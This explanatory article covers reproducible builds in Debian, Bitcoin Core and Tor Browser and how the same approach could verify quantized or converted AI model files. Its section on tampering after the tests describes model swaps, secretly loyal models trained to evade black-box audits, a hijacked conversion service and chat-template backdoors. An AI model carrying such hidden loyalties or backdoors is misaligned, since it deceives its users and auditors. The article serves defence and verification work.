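# Reproducible builds and the independent rebuilding of converted, merged and quantized AI models

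## What an independent rebuild checks

A program's build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source, instructions and environment and get identical bytes. Free-software developers adopted the practice so users could check whether a released program came from its published source code. AI models now raise a similar problem, because a developer runs safety and capability tests on one file, and somebody then converts that file to another format, combines it with other models or compresses it before most people use it. An independent rebuild repeats those steps from the tested file and compares the result with the file the publisher released.

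### Source code and compiled programs

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run but people can hardly read. Most users download only the binary. The Reproducible Builds project points out that anyone may inspect free software's source code for malicious flaws, but most users have no way to confirm that the binary corresponds to it. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on rebuilding the Debian operating system, adds that even the people who build the binaries do not really know whether the source and binary match.

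This makes the build machine a good place to attack. Developers may notice a change to the source, but an intruder who interferes during the build can leave the source looking clean. SolarWinds suffered such an attack on Orion, its network management software. The intruders installed a program on a build server. When Orion was being compiled, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into customers' systems. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of that program, also found safeguards that kept the builds from failing, since a failed build might have alerted the developers. Krebs on Security (2021) dates the first update with the intruders' test code to October 2019 and the backdoor to February 2020. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. If Orion's build had been reproducible, anyone with the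 clean source and a clean machine could have rebuilt the update and seen that the files differed.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The artifacts are the outputs people want, such as an executable or an installation package, and usually exclude by-products like build logs. The build environment includes the versions of other software that the build depends on, the configuration flags and sometimes even the computer's language setting. Whoever claims reproducibility decides which of these attributes matter, so the claim means little without a list of them. The project advises keeping that list short.

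A build can also meet the definition of reproducible without anybody having repeated it. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that independent parties have reproduced. A person or service that does this work is a rebuilder. The rebuilder establishes only that the build corresponds to its source. As Levsen tells Debian developers, insecure software remains insecure even when someone builds it reproducibly.

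Rebuilders normally compare files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints of fixed length computed from files of any size. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Identical files always have identical hashes, and changing a single bit anywhere in a file gives a completely different hash, so two people can compare files of many gigabytes by comparing one line of text. The method assumes that nobody can, in practice, construct two different files with the same hash. A mismatch shows that two files differ, but not what differs, by how much, or whether it matters, because a different date stamp changes the hash as completely as a backdoor does.

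### From an evaluated checkpoint to a released file

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the computer uses to calculate each piece of text. Developers arrange the weights in grids called tensors, and even a small model has hundreds of them. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. The evaluated checkpoint is the one they tested for safety and capability. A derived file is any model file made from a checkpoint by conversion, merging or quantization.

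People make derived files for practical reasons. Files in some older formats can run hidden code when opened, so many publishers convert their models to safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers. Others convert to GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Merging combines the weights of several related models, often by some form of averaging, in the hope of joining their abilities without more training.

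Quantization saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for many laptops and graphics cards. At 4 bits it needs 3.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scale factors that turn the small integers back into approximate weights. Quantization often speeds up text generation too, because the processor has less data to fetch. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes quantization after training as the standard way to deploy large models when memory is limited.

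Heron is an imaginary model with seven billion weights. A lab trains it, saves a checkpoint in safetensors, and publishes that checkpoint with its test results. A volunteer unconnected with the lab downloads the checkpoint and converts it to a 16-bit GGUF file. This file also includes the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with, and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. The volunteer then runs Heron on sample text to produce a calibration file, which contains statistics on which weights affect the output most. Finally, the volunteer quantizes the GGUF file to about 4 bits per weight, using the calibration file to decide where accuracy matters, and uploads the result, which is between four and five gigabytes. Before quantizing, a hobbyist might also merge Heron with another model, such as a version of Heron that someone has trained further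 on Spanish.

Most people who run Heron at home use the volunteer's file, which the lab never tested. In software, a rebuild ties a binary to source code that people can read, and notes from a working session at a 2025 summit, Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, include "human verifiable inputs" among the ideas for a revised definition. People cannot verify seven billion weights by reading them. They learn about a checkpoint mainly by testing it, so rebuilding a model file is useful because it ties the file to the checkpoint that somebody tested.

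### Tampering after the tests

Every step between the test and the download gives somebody a chance to alter the model. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes "model swap" attacks, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate weights. The adversary could be an employee or a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the network. The report singles out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A swap could be used to install a secret loyalty, which is hidden training that makes a model serve one actor's interests without its users or auditors knowing. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, says that swapping out an audited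 model is probably the easiest route to a secretly loyal AI wherever companies do not reliably prevent it, and that frontier companies probably do not yet do so. Attackers can also target services that convert models for other people. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that an attacker could take over the safetensors conversion service on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and tamper with models during conversion.

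The evidence here is expert judgment and a demonstration, and HiddenLayer stopped once it had confirmed the weakness. Still, retesting the derived file, the obvious alternative to rebuilding it, looks weak against a careful attacker. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models so that they escape black-box audits, in which auditors question a model without examining its weights. Its companion summary, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models to favor a particular actor under specific conditions. With realistic levels of access, black-box auditors could not tell these models from ordinary ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general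 form.

Comparing a released file with a rebuilt one can reveal tampering without the verifier having to guess what the attacker wanted. If the two files should be identical, the comparison exposes any alteration, including one that no test would trigger. Banerjee and Aarne accordingly recommend signed checkpoints, provenance checks at each stage of development, and independent verification that the deployed model matches the checkpoint the company authorized. If the deployed file should be an exact copy of the checkpoint, comparing their hashes is enough. Quantizing the model changes the hash even if everyone behaved honestly, so a verifier has to redo the quantization to know what hash to expect.

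### What a signature shows

Model publishers have begun to sign their files, but signatures don't make rebuilding unnecessary. To sign a file, a publisher combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. This protects users from impostors and from websites that alter the file in transit.

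A digital signature does not show how the publisher made the file. Google Cloud documents that the SolarWinds backdoor was in a component signed with SolarWinds' own signature. The signature correctly identified the publisher, but the program did not match its source.

The gap is wider with Heron because the lab signs the checkpoint and a separate party, the volunteer, signs the quantized file. Liu and Tsai (2026) begin their study of quantized models, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, with this problem: a dishonest quantizer can put a valid signature on a backdoored file, and no signature links that file to the weights the lab signed. If the lab did its own quantizing, it would make both signatures, but an insider who altered the model before the second signing would still get a valid signature on it.

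The hash that many publishers print beside a download has a similar limit. *Modelstamp* (2026) distinguishes recreating an artifact from its inputs from checking it against a reference recorded earlier. If a download matches the volunteer's printed hash, the user knows it is the file the volunteer uploaded. To check whether the volunteer faithfully produced that file from the checkpoint, someone has to rebuild it.

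### When a hash comparison is decisive

Liu and Tsai write the making of a derived file as a function, which helps to keep track of what a rebuilder needs:

**Q = T(W, recipe, C, M; E)**

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Heron example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The derived file | The volunteer's 4-bit GGUF file |
| T | The transformation | Quantization with llama.cpp |
| W | The weights that go in | The 16-bit GGUF file |
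| recipe | The settings, including the number format of each tensor | About 4 bits for most tensors, more for some |
| C | The calibration file | The volunteer's statistics from sample text |
| M | The non-weight parts | Tokenizer, chat template, descriptive metadata |
| E | The build environment | Version of llama.cpp, compiler and its settings, processor type |

(Liu and Tsai use θ for the recipe.) The semicolon separates the inputs and settings from the circumstances in which the program ran.

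In this example, W is the volunteer's 16-bit file, which was converted from the lab's checkpoint. A rebuilder who starts from that file and reproduces Q has checked the quantization but not the earlier conversion. To link the quantized file to the evaluated checkpoint, the rebuilder must apply the formula again, with the checkpoint as W and the 16-bit GGUF file as Q. The calibration file also depends on the text and environment the volunteer used when running the model to make it.

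To check the volunteer's file, a rebuilder computes their own version, Q′, from the same inputs and compares the two files' hashes. If the hashes match, the published file is what the declared inputs produce. A match in one environment is enough, so a rebuilder who does not know what computer the volunteer used can try several.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Honest rebuilders with the same W, recipe, C and M could get different files if their compilers or processors round numbers differently. The published file might then differ from Q′ because the volunteer tampered with it, or only because the volunteer used a different computer. Liu and Tsai define B as 0 if every honest run gives the same bytes and 1 if any two runs differ. B must be 0 for a mismatch to show that the published file did not come from the declared inputs.

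In a pilot, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce a popular publisher's quantized version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They used the publisher's own 16-bit file and calibration file and ran the quantization on two types of processor, with two compiler settings on each. The four runs produced three different files, and none matched the published one. This result doesn't suggest that the publisher cheated, but comparing hashes alone could not have ruled out cheating.

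One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file if B is 0 across the environments that rebuilders actually use, even if it isn't 0 on every computer. A publisher can achieve this by recording E fully enough for others to copy it, or by choosing settings under which different machines produce the same file.

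## How Debian, Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser are rebuilt

Software projects have two main ways of giving different people the same build environment. Debian, a free operating system, records what software was installed on the build machine so that a rebuilder can recreate that machine later. Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for taking part in the Bitcoin network, and Tor Browser, which hides its users' location from the websites they visit, specify the environment in advance, so everyone who builds a release starts from the same specification.

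### Debian's record of each build

Debian distributes programs as packages, which are compressed files containing a program and its installation instructions. A developer uploads a source package, and Debian's build machines compile it into binary packages for several types of processor. Each build machine also writes a .buildinfo file, which lists the hashes of the finished packages, the processor type, some of the machine's settings, and the exact version of every package that the compiler and other build tools needed.

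Levsen likens .buildinfo files, which Debian's developers designed in 2014, to a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. Such inventories don't always include the compiler. The developer kpcyrd called this a missed opportunity in a mailing-list thread on US government guidelines for the inventories. Engelen (2026) returned to the thread this August in *RFC "2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials"*. People need the exact compiler version to repeat a build and to work out whether certain security flaws affect a program. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, makes a similar point about Python's package index. Even if a rebuild never gives identical bytes, a record of the build tools helps people find the files that a compromised tool produced.

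To repeat a build, a rebuilder gives the .buildinfo file to debrebuild, a program that runs three other tools. First, debootsnap finds which dated copies of Debian's archive contain the package versions listed in the file. Then mmdebstrap installs those versions as a small, separate Debian system, and sbuild compiles the source package inside it. The rebuilder compares the result with the package on Debian's servers.

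This works only if somebody has kept the old packages, and Debian maintains a public archive of them. A study of F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android programs, suggests how much that matters. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible (summarized in the July report of Reproducible Builds, 2026). They could build 83% of them, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of the versions that built, 94% still came out identical. Missing dependencies therefore caused more than twice as many unsuccessful rebuilds as changed output did.

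### Rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes

Since 2015, the Reproducible Builds project has been building Debian packages twice under deliberately different conditions. The second build may use a different date, time zone, language or number of processor cores, and a tool called disorderfs can present files in a shuffled order. This is a good way to find packages whose contents change with the build conditions. But because the project builds both copies itself, the test wouldn't reveal that an intruder had altered a package on Debian's download servers, even if every package passed.

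In the second half of 2024, developers therefore launched reproduce.debian.net, which rebuilds the packages that Debian actually distributes and copies the original build conditions as closely as it can. The service runs rebuilderd, a program that kpcyrd began writing in 2019. Rebuilderd monitors an operating system's official package list, sends each package to a worker machine to be rebuilt, and publishes whether the result matched the official one. Volunteers also run rebuilderd for Arch Linux and Fedora, which are also based on Linux.

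Some developers call the new test easy because it doesn't look for conditions that break a build. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team disagrees. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) writes that what matters to users is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries "*they* use". In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes rebuilding the official packages as the only way reproducible builds can show whether an attacker has compromised a build system.

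Debian names its releases after characters in the film *Toy Story*. Trixie is the current stable release and forky will be the next. Levsen gave these results from reproduce.debian.net on May 9, 2026, for packages built for amd64, the processor type in most personal computers, and for packages that work on any processor:

| Collection | Contents | Identical on amd64 | Source packages failing on amd64 | Identical, any-processor packages |
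|---|---|---|---|---|
| unstable | Newest uploads | 97.6% | 469 | 98.0% |
| forky | Next release | 97.2% | 512 | 98.3% |
| trixie | Current stable release | 95.6% | 803 | 91.7% |
| trixie-proposed-updates | Fixes awaiting the next minor release | 85.0% | 19 | 91.6% |
| trixie-backports | Newer programs adapted for trixie | 83.5% | 32 | 79.5% |
| trixie-security | Security fixes for trixie | 82.7% | 15 | 82.9% |

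The older test gives a slightly lower figure for forky. On its undated status page, Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of amd64 packages as reproducible under varied conditions, 3.3% as built but different, and 0.9% as failing to build. The two services count packages differently, so the gap between their results only roughly measures how many packages need a carefully copied environment.

The security collection is small, so repairing a few of its 15 failing source packages would raise the percentage considerably. But anyone who refused to install unreproduced packages in May would have missed about one in six of the packages with security fixes.

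A user can check a computer with the program debian-repro-status, which looks up every installed package. In Levsen's example, rebuilders had failed to reproduce 60 of 2,268 packages, so the system was 97.35% reproducible.

### Why honest builds differ

Levsen's slide on the common causes of mismatches lists "timestamps" six times, then build paths, then "all the rest". Timestamps get into packages in many ways. A program may print its build date with its version, documentation tools put the date at the foot of each page, and archive formats store when each file last changed.

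The usual fix is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which stores a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Debian takes the date from the latest entry in the package's list of changes. Build tools that support the setting use that date instead of the computer's clock, so a later rebuild produces the same timestamps. For tools that don't support it, Debian has a program called strip-nondeterminism, which removes known kinds of stray data from the finished files.

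A build path is the location of the folder where a program is compiled. Compilers often copy it into the debugging information that helps programmers trace a crash to a line of source code. If one person builds a program in `/home/anna/editor` and another in `/tmp/editor`, the compiled files differ even though the programs work identically. To avoid this, developers can tell the compiler to replace the start of the path with a fixed name, or rebuilders can use the same path as the original build.

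The remaining causes are more varied. An archive's contents can follow the order in which the computer lists its files, so careful build scripts sort the files first. Rebuilders got inconsistent results for the Debian package condor until Vagrant Cascadian found that it included the version of the build machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. GNOME Clocks, an alarm program, stopped being reproducible when a new version began generating sound files with changing serial numbers, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Jeremy Bicha fixed this by using a different audio converter.

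Sometimes builds differ deliberately. In its April report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes Rust programs that include random bytes as a secret, to protect against attackers who try to overload them. kpcyrd pointed out that the secret offers little protection in a program that everyone downloads ready-made, because anyone can read it out of the file.

To find such causes, developers use diffoscope, a program that compares two files and reports where they differ. It unpacks packages and any archives inside them, then translates the contents into readable text where it can. The report might show that two packages differ only in a date on one line, whereas comparing the packages directly would show only that thousands of compressed bytes had changed.

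Diffoscope can miss the cause of a difference if that cause lies outside the files being compared. Gevers gives the example of programs that differ only in their build ID, a short identifier that the build tools calculate from the program's contents. The ID may have changed because of a difference in the debugging information, which Debian moves to a separate package. Because reproduce.debian.net doesn't yet compare those packages automatically, a rebuilder who sees only an unexplained difference in the ID has to compare them too.

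Most of these differences don't affect how a program runs, and developers can remove them. (Rounding differences in a quantized model are harder to deal with because they affect the weights.) But an investigator has to find the cause of a mismatch before dismissing it because, as Levsen notes on the slide, there might be backdoors among the other differences.

### Debian's rule of 2026

An unexplained mismatch is a less useful warning when hundreds of packages fail to reproduce for harmless reasons. In May 2026 Debian's release team took a step towards making such failures rare. New uploads enter the unstable collection and, after automatic checks, move to testing, which eventually becomes the next release. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the software controlling this move now blocks new packages that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce, as well as updates that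 make a previously reproducible package unreproducible.

The team announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages", but is applying the principle gradually. Unreproducible packages that were already in testing can stay. Developers can ask for exceptions, and the team can ignore results from particular types of processor. It has also exempted the small packages that Debian's installer uses.

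Debian's formal policy is weaker still. Since 2017, it has said that packages "should" build reproducibly. In May, Levsen suggested in slides that this might become a "must" for new packages in 2026 and for all packages in 2027. By July, Levsen had replaced both dates with "202?" in the slides for a later talk, *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there* (2026). Levsen wants the release after forky to have no unreproducible packages in its main collection, and regards reaching 100% as a political decision, with temporary exemptions for the hardest cases.

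Fedora has a similar goal of 99% for version 45. Levsen's July slides list several areas where Fedora has no easy fix, including Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only signed software. Rebuilders can't produce the same signed file because they don't have the publisher's secret key. Bitcoin Core's developers have found a workaround for this.

### Bitcoin Core's two rounds of hashes

A tampered copy of Bitcoin Core could steal its users' money, and nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment. In 2011 the developers adopted Gitian, a tool that ran each build in a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a fixed list of inputs. Several people built each release and published signed hashes. However, Gitian used ready-made compilers from Ubuntu, another version of Linux, so every builder depended on the same binaries.

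Bitcoin Core moved to Guix with version 22.0, in 2021. Guix is a package manager, a program that installs other programs, and it can build compilers and other tools from source. Recent versions of Guix can start from a 357-byte program and work up to a modern compiler in stages. Bitcoin Core's scripts specify an exact version of Guix, which determines the version of every tool in the build.

Windows and macOS warn users about programs without a recognized code signature, so Bitcoin Core's developers have to sign those versions. A hash comparison between an outsider's unsigned file and the signed download would always fail. The release process therefore has two rounds:

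1. Each builder downloads the source code for the release and runs a script called guix-build, which produces unsigned versions for Linux, Windows and macOS.
2. A second script, guix-attest, lists the hashes of these files. The builder signs the list and adds it to guix.sigs, a public collection of builders' results.
3. Once at least three builders' hashes match, the people who hold the code-signing keys sign the Windows and macOS versions. They publish the signatures as separate files.
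4. Each builder attaches those signatures to their own unsigned copies with a script called guix-codesign, then lists and signs the new hashes.
5. The maintainers publish the final files with a list of hashes and the matching builders' signatures on that list.

Outsiders can therefore reproduce the signed download exactly without the secret key. The two rounds also make a mismatch easier to trace. If two builders' results match in the first round but differ in the second, the problem arose when one of them attached the signatures, so they don't need to investigate the compiler.

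More than ten people usually attest to a major Bitcoin Core release, including the project's developers and others who build releases as a service to users. Each uses their own computer and signing key, so an attacker who broke into one builder's machine would produce hashes that conflicted with everyone else's.

An honest builder can also cause a conflict. Bitcoin Core's scripts normally set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the date of the latest change in the source code, but they used to accept any value that other software had already set on the builder's computer. This could put a different date in the files and change their hashes. In 2025 the developers made the scripts stop with an error if a value is already set, unless the builder deliberately overrides the check. A small gap like this in a recipe can go unnoticed for years, until someone with an unusual setup tries to follow it.

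### Tor Browser

The Tor Project began making its browser reproducible in 2013. Tor's users include dissidents and journalists, and some governments want to identify them. Mike Perry, who then led the browser's development, explained the reasoning in the project's blog post *Deterministic Builds Part One* (2013). He argued that attackers had good reason to target developers' own computers, because malicious code on one build machine could reach every user through the next release. If several people have to build the browser and get the same result, infecting one machine is no longer enough, and an attacker has less to gain by threatening a single developer.

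The Tor developers started with Gitian, which Bitcoin's developers were already using, and later moved to rbm (Reproducible Build Manager). Tor Browser consists of a modified version of Firefox, the Tor program and many smaller components. Each component has an rbm configuration file that specifies its inputs and build commands. rbm builds each component in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of an operating system, and then assembles the browser. The configuration also covers the compilers, which the Tor developers build from source.

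At least two people on the Tor Browser team build each release on separate machines. Each build produces a list of SHA-256 hashes, one per installer. The team compares the lists before signing, then publishes hashes for both the unsigned and signed versions.

An outsider can run the same scripts and compare the results with the unsigned list. To check the Windows installer that people download, the outsider first removes its code signature with a standard tool and then calculates the hash. Bitcoin Core's builders instead add the published signature to their own copy, so the comparison covers every byte of the download. Someone who removes a signature has to trust the tool to remove nothing else.

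### How many rebuilders must agree

The projects differ in who does the rebuilding and in how much an ordinary user sees of it:

| | Debian | Bitcoin Core | Tor Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rebuilds | reproduce.debian.net and a few other services | Usually more than ten developers and volunteers | At least two members of the browser team; outsiders can repeat the build |
| How many must agree | One service's result decides whether a package may enter testing | At least three builders before code signing | Two builders before signing |
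| What an ordinary user checks | Debian's signature, automatically | The download's hash, with signatures from several builders | The Tor Project's signature, automatically for updates |

Of the three projects, only Bitcoin Core presents the rebuilders' signatures to its users. Its verification script requires, by default, at least three valid signatures from people whose keys the user trusts, but users have to choose to run it and decide which keys to trust. Most users of Debian and Tor Browser rely on the publisher's signature alone.

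Debian users can now try a stricter arrangement with repro-threshold, a program that Reproducible Builds (2026) presents in its June report. Whenever Debian's software installer downloads a package, repro-threshold requests signed confirmation from several rebuilders that they reproduced it, and allows the installation only if enough of them confirm. The user chooses how many rebuilders to query and how many must confirm. The package's dependencies must pass as well, so one unreproducible library can block many programs.

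Suppose a user consults *n* rebuilders and requires confirmation from *m* of them. An attacker who has altered a package needs false confirmations from *m* rebuilders. The user will reject an unaltered package if more than *n* − *m* rebuilders fail to reproduce it. If the user requires two out of three, an attacker has to control two rebuilders, and one faulty rebuilder can't block an update. Requiring all three would make an attack harder, but the failure of any one would then block the update.

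A two-out-of-three vote can also cause a valid warning to be ignored. If an attacker controls two of the rebuilders, the third one's mismatch is the only sign of trouble, and it can expose the bad file only if somebody investigates it.

Many disagreements between rebuilders have innocent causes. In May 2026 a developer called cen reported that Arch Linux's official rebuilder had reproduced the text-search program grep, while cen's own rebuilder had not. Both services were working properly, but the build downloads translations from another website, and these can change between rebuilds. Nobody had recorded the translations or kept them constant. cen suggested that rebuilders repeat successful builds at increasing intervals to catch packages that are reproducible only for a short while.

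A single report of a mismatch therefore justifies an investigation but not an accusation. Another rebuilder can try the same package, and diffoscope can show what changed. A published match is much stronger evidence, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to produce the right bytes. But the match is only as trustworthy as the rebuilder who reports it, and several services controlled by one person add little more assurance than one. Levsen counts five or six rebuilderd services for Debian and about five for Arch Linux, but only one for Fedora. Levsen asked the audience "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" when calling for volunteers to set up more services.

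### Is the effort worth it?

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher then at Google, argued in *You don't need reproducible builds* (2020) that users gain little from reproducible builds because they still have to trust the vendor's source code. A malicious vendor can hide a flaw in the source that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and a rebuild will reproduce it.

This objection is correct about malicious vendors. Rebuilding can't detect malicious source, such as the backdoor that an attacker planted in the release files of the xz compression software in 2024. It also can't expose a compromised compiler that all the rebuilders share. They could look for one through diverse double-compilation, which involves building the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

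In the SolarWinds attack, however, the vendor was the victim and its source was clean. Cannon cites the case as proof that the benefit isn't hypothetical. A vendor could protect itself from such an attack by rebuilding its own releases in private. But users would still depend on the vendor's honesty, and an insider with enough authority could interfere with both builds. Public rebuilding forces a dishonest vendor to put the attack in the published source, where others can find it. This argument is strongest for free software, because outsiders can't rebuild a program from secret source. They would need some other assurance, such as secure hardware that signs a record of the build.

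Another common complaint is that rebuilders have caught very few attacks. When Debian announced its new rule, an anonymous commenter on Hacker News (2026) claimed that reproducible builds wouldn't have solved any problem in Debian since the effort began and had wasted thousands of hours of developers' time. Another commenter replied that nobody had promised protection against bad code from a program's own authors.

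The lack of detected attacks is weak evidence either way. Until the second half of 2024, Debian's main testing system only compared its own test builds with each other, so it could not have detected an intruder on the official build machines. There may also have been no intruder. Attackers may avoid a build system that other people check, but attacks prevented this way are hard to count.

The work has also benefited developers in other ways. Constant rebuilding reveals packages that no longer compile, and Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs that had affected reproducibility in Debian. In August 2025, according to Reproducible Builds (2025), a package that had stopped being reproducible led developers to a problem with the security policies of AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what programs can do. Lucas Nussbaum has extended the checking to an earlier step by setting up debaudit, which Giraud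 announced as a service for verifying the integrity and reproducibility of Debian's source packages.

There is more evidence so far on whether large projects can make their builds reproducible than on how many attacks this prevents. For *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), Marcel Fourné and colleagues interviewed 24 people from the Reproducible Builds project. They found that progress depended heavily on highly motivated individuals and on good communication with each program's original developers, who often have to make the necessary changes. The interviewees already believed in reproducible builds, so the study is better evidence of the work involved than of the value of doing it.

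For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Julien Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from old versions of the Nix package collection. Nix is a package manager that, like Guix, specifies each package's inputs exactly. More than 99% of the packages still compiled. The share that came out identical ranged from 69% to 91%, with an upward trend between 2017 and 2023, and build dates accounted for about 15% of the mismatches. In a longer 2026 report, the same researchers found rates of up to 93% in 2024. They also noted that the early rates were much lower even though Nix already specified its inputs exactly, so recording the environment can't have been the only reason the rates rose. Developers also had to find and repair the programs that gave different results in the same environment.

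The rates are far lower where few developers have done that work. Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from Python's package index and found that two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 projects that publish instructions for building a container. Only 56% produced a container, and 2.7% of those containers were identical when built again. Changing the build settings raised this to about 21%, and the rest would have needed further repairs.

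## What a rebuilder of a model file must be given

llama.cpp does not write anything like Debian's .buildinfo file when it quantizes a model. It records each tensor's number format in the GGUF file, but not its own version or how somebody compiled it. A rebuilder has to look for the missing details in the publisher's repository (the model's folder on Hugging Face) and on the model card, the page that describes the model.

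### The five inputs

The rebuilder first needs the exact weights that went into the quantizing program. For a GGUF release, this usually means the publisher's own 16-bit file. The rebuilder needs that file's SHA-256 hash as well as the model's name, because a publisher can replace files without renaming the repository. Someone who starts from a different revision will get a mismatch that looks like tampering. It is also easy to start from the wrong model, because the "base model" named on the card of a fine-tuned release may be the parent, which has different weights.

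A rebuilder needs the format of every tensor as well as the name of the quantization preset. Q4_K_M, for example, is a llama.cpp preset that stores most weights in about 4 bits, but publishers can override it for individual tensors. Liu and Tsai examined a Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, in which 75 of the 335 tensors didn't match what the preset produces. The publisher had kept some at 32 bits and stored others in 5-, 6- or 8-bit formats. A rebuilder who knows only the name "Q4_K_M" will fail to reproduce this file, even though the publisher did nothing dishonest. The rebuilder can copy the formats from the GGUF file's header, which lists them for every tensor.

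If the publisher used a calibration file, the rebuilder needs that same file. Quantizing without it can change the scale factors, and a new one made from the same sample text may contain slightly different statistics. llama.cpp normally records in the GGUF file that the publisher used a calibration file, but publishers can turn this off with `--hide-imatrix`, so the rebuilder may not know that anything is missing.

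Without the original tokenizer and chat template, a rebuilt file has a different hash even if every weight is right. Many rebuilders will copy both from the published file, which leaves them unchecked. Liu and Tsai cite two papers from 2026 that demonstrate backdoors planted in the chat template, with the weights unchanged. The rebuilder should therefore get the tokenizer and template from the evaluated checkpoint, or at least compare them with it. Other metadata can cause a harmless mismatch. llama.cpp records the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer, so a different folder name changes the hash, much as build paths do in Debian.

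Finally, the rebuilder needs the build environment, including any compiler settings that affect rounding. The most important setting in Liu and Tsai's tests was floating-point contraction, which lets a compiler combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. That tiny difference can lead llama.cpp to choose another scale factor for a block of weights, which changes the stored integers. Some older llama.cpp releases are also tailored to the processor of the computer that compiles them, so the rebuilder has to know which instructions that processor supports. The number of processor threads doesn't seem to matter, so a record can leave it out.

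A .buildinfo file covers much of this for a Debian package. The rebuilder doesn't need a separate recipe, because the source package contains the build instructions. The file also describes the build tools more completely, because each version number identifies a binary in Debian's archive, whereas a llama.cpp release number identifies source code, which two people may compile differently. An ordinary package has no equivalent of the calibration file, which somebody makes by running the model.

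Model publishers would do well to keep build information separate from the model file, as Debian keeps its .buildinfo file separate from the package. Liu and Tsai recommend that GGUF files record the quantizer's version and build settings, which would help a rebuilder find the right environment. But if llama.cpp wrote the compiler's name into the file, two people with different compilers would get different file hashes even when all their weights were identical. They would have to compare the weights separately or leave those fields out of the hash.

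### A census of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular GGUF releases come with enough information for a rebuild. In August 2026 they listed the 200 GGUF repositories downloaded most from Hugging Face in the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferring a Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 megabytes to read its header.

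They scored each repository on four questions:

1. Can an outsider obtain the source weights?
2. Is there a record of the quantizing program and its version?
3. Can an outsider obtain the calibration file, if there are signs that the publisher used one?
4. Is there a record of any part of the build environment?

A repository had to pass on all four. Because GGUF has no standard field for the program's version or the environment, the census scored questions 2 and 4 together. The field `general.quantization_version` gives the revision of the quantization format, not the llama.cpp release. The census didn't score the tensor formats or the tokenizer and chat template separately, because the published file already contains them.

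| What Liu and Tsai looked for | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| A pass on all four questions | 0 |
| Source weights and any calibration file, counting weights in the declared base model's repository | 148 (74.7%) |
| The same, but with a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself | 111 (56.1%) |
| The llama.cpp release, named on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for quantizing, in the header or on the card | 0 |

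The 148 repositories lacked only a record of the version and environment, while the other 50 also lacked source weights or a calibration file. The 148 is an upper bound, because for a model that somebody has trained further it may count the parent's weights as the source. The stricter figure of 111 better describes how many repositories would let a rebuilder start from the publisher's own file. Both figures could still be too high, because the census counted a publisher as having used no calibration file when there was no trace of one.

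Publishers might have put the missing details on their model cards, so Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards for release numbers and checked every hit by hand. Nineteen cards named a llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates. Sixty cards mentioned hardware such as Apple's processors, but only for running the model. Liu and Tsai also gave 12 cards to AI agents, one per card, and told each agent to disprove the finding that the release was unverifiable. None succeeded, although one card contained a few build settings. The search of all the cards is better evidence, because the agents knew the expected answer and this may have influenced them.

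The result of 0 out of 198 is partly due to the test's design. GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. The census also measures only what publishers disclosed. They may have private records of how they made their files, and a file can be reproducible even if nobody has published the instructions.

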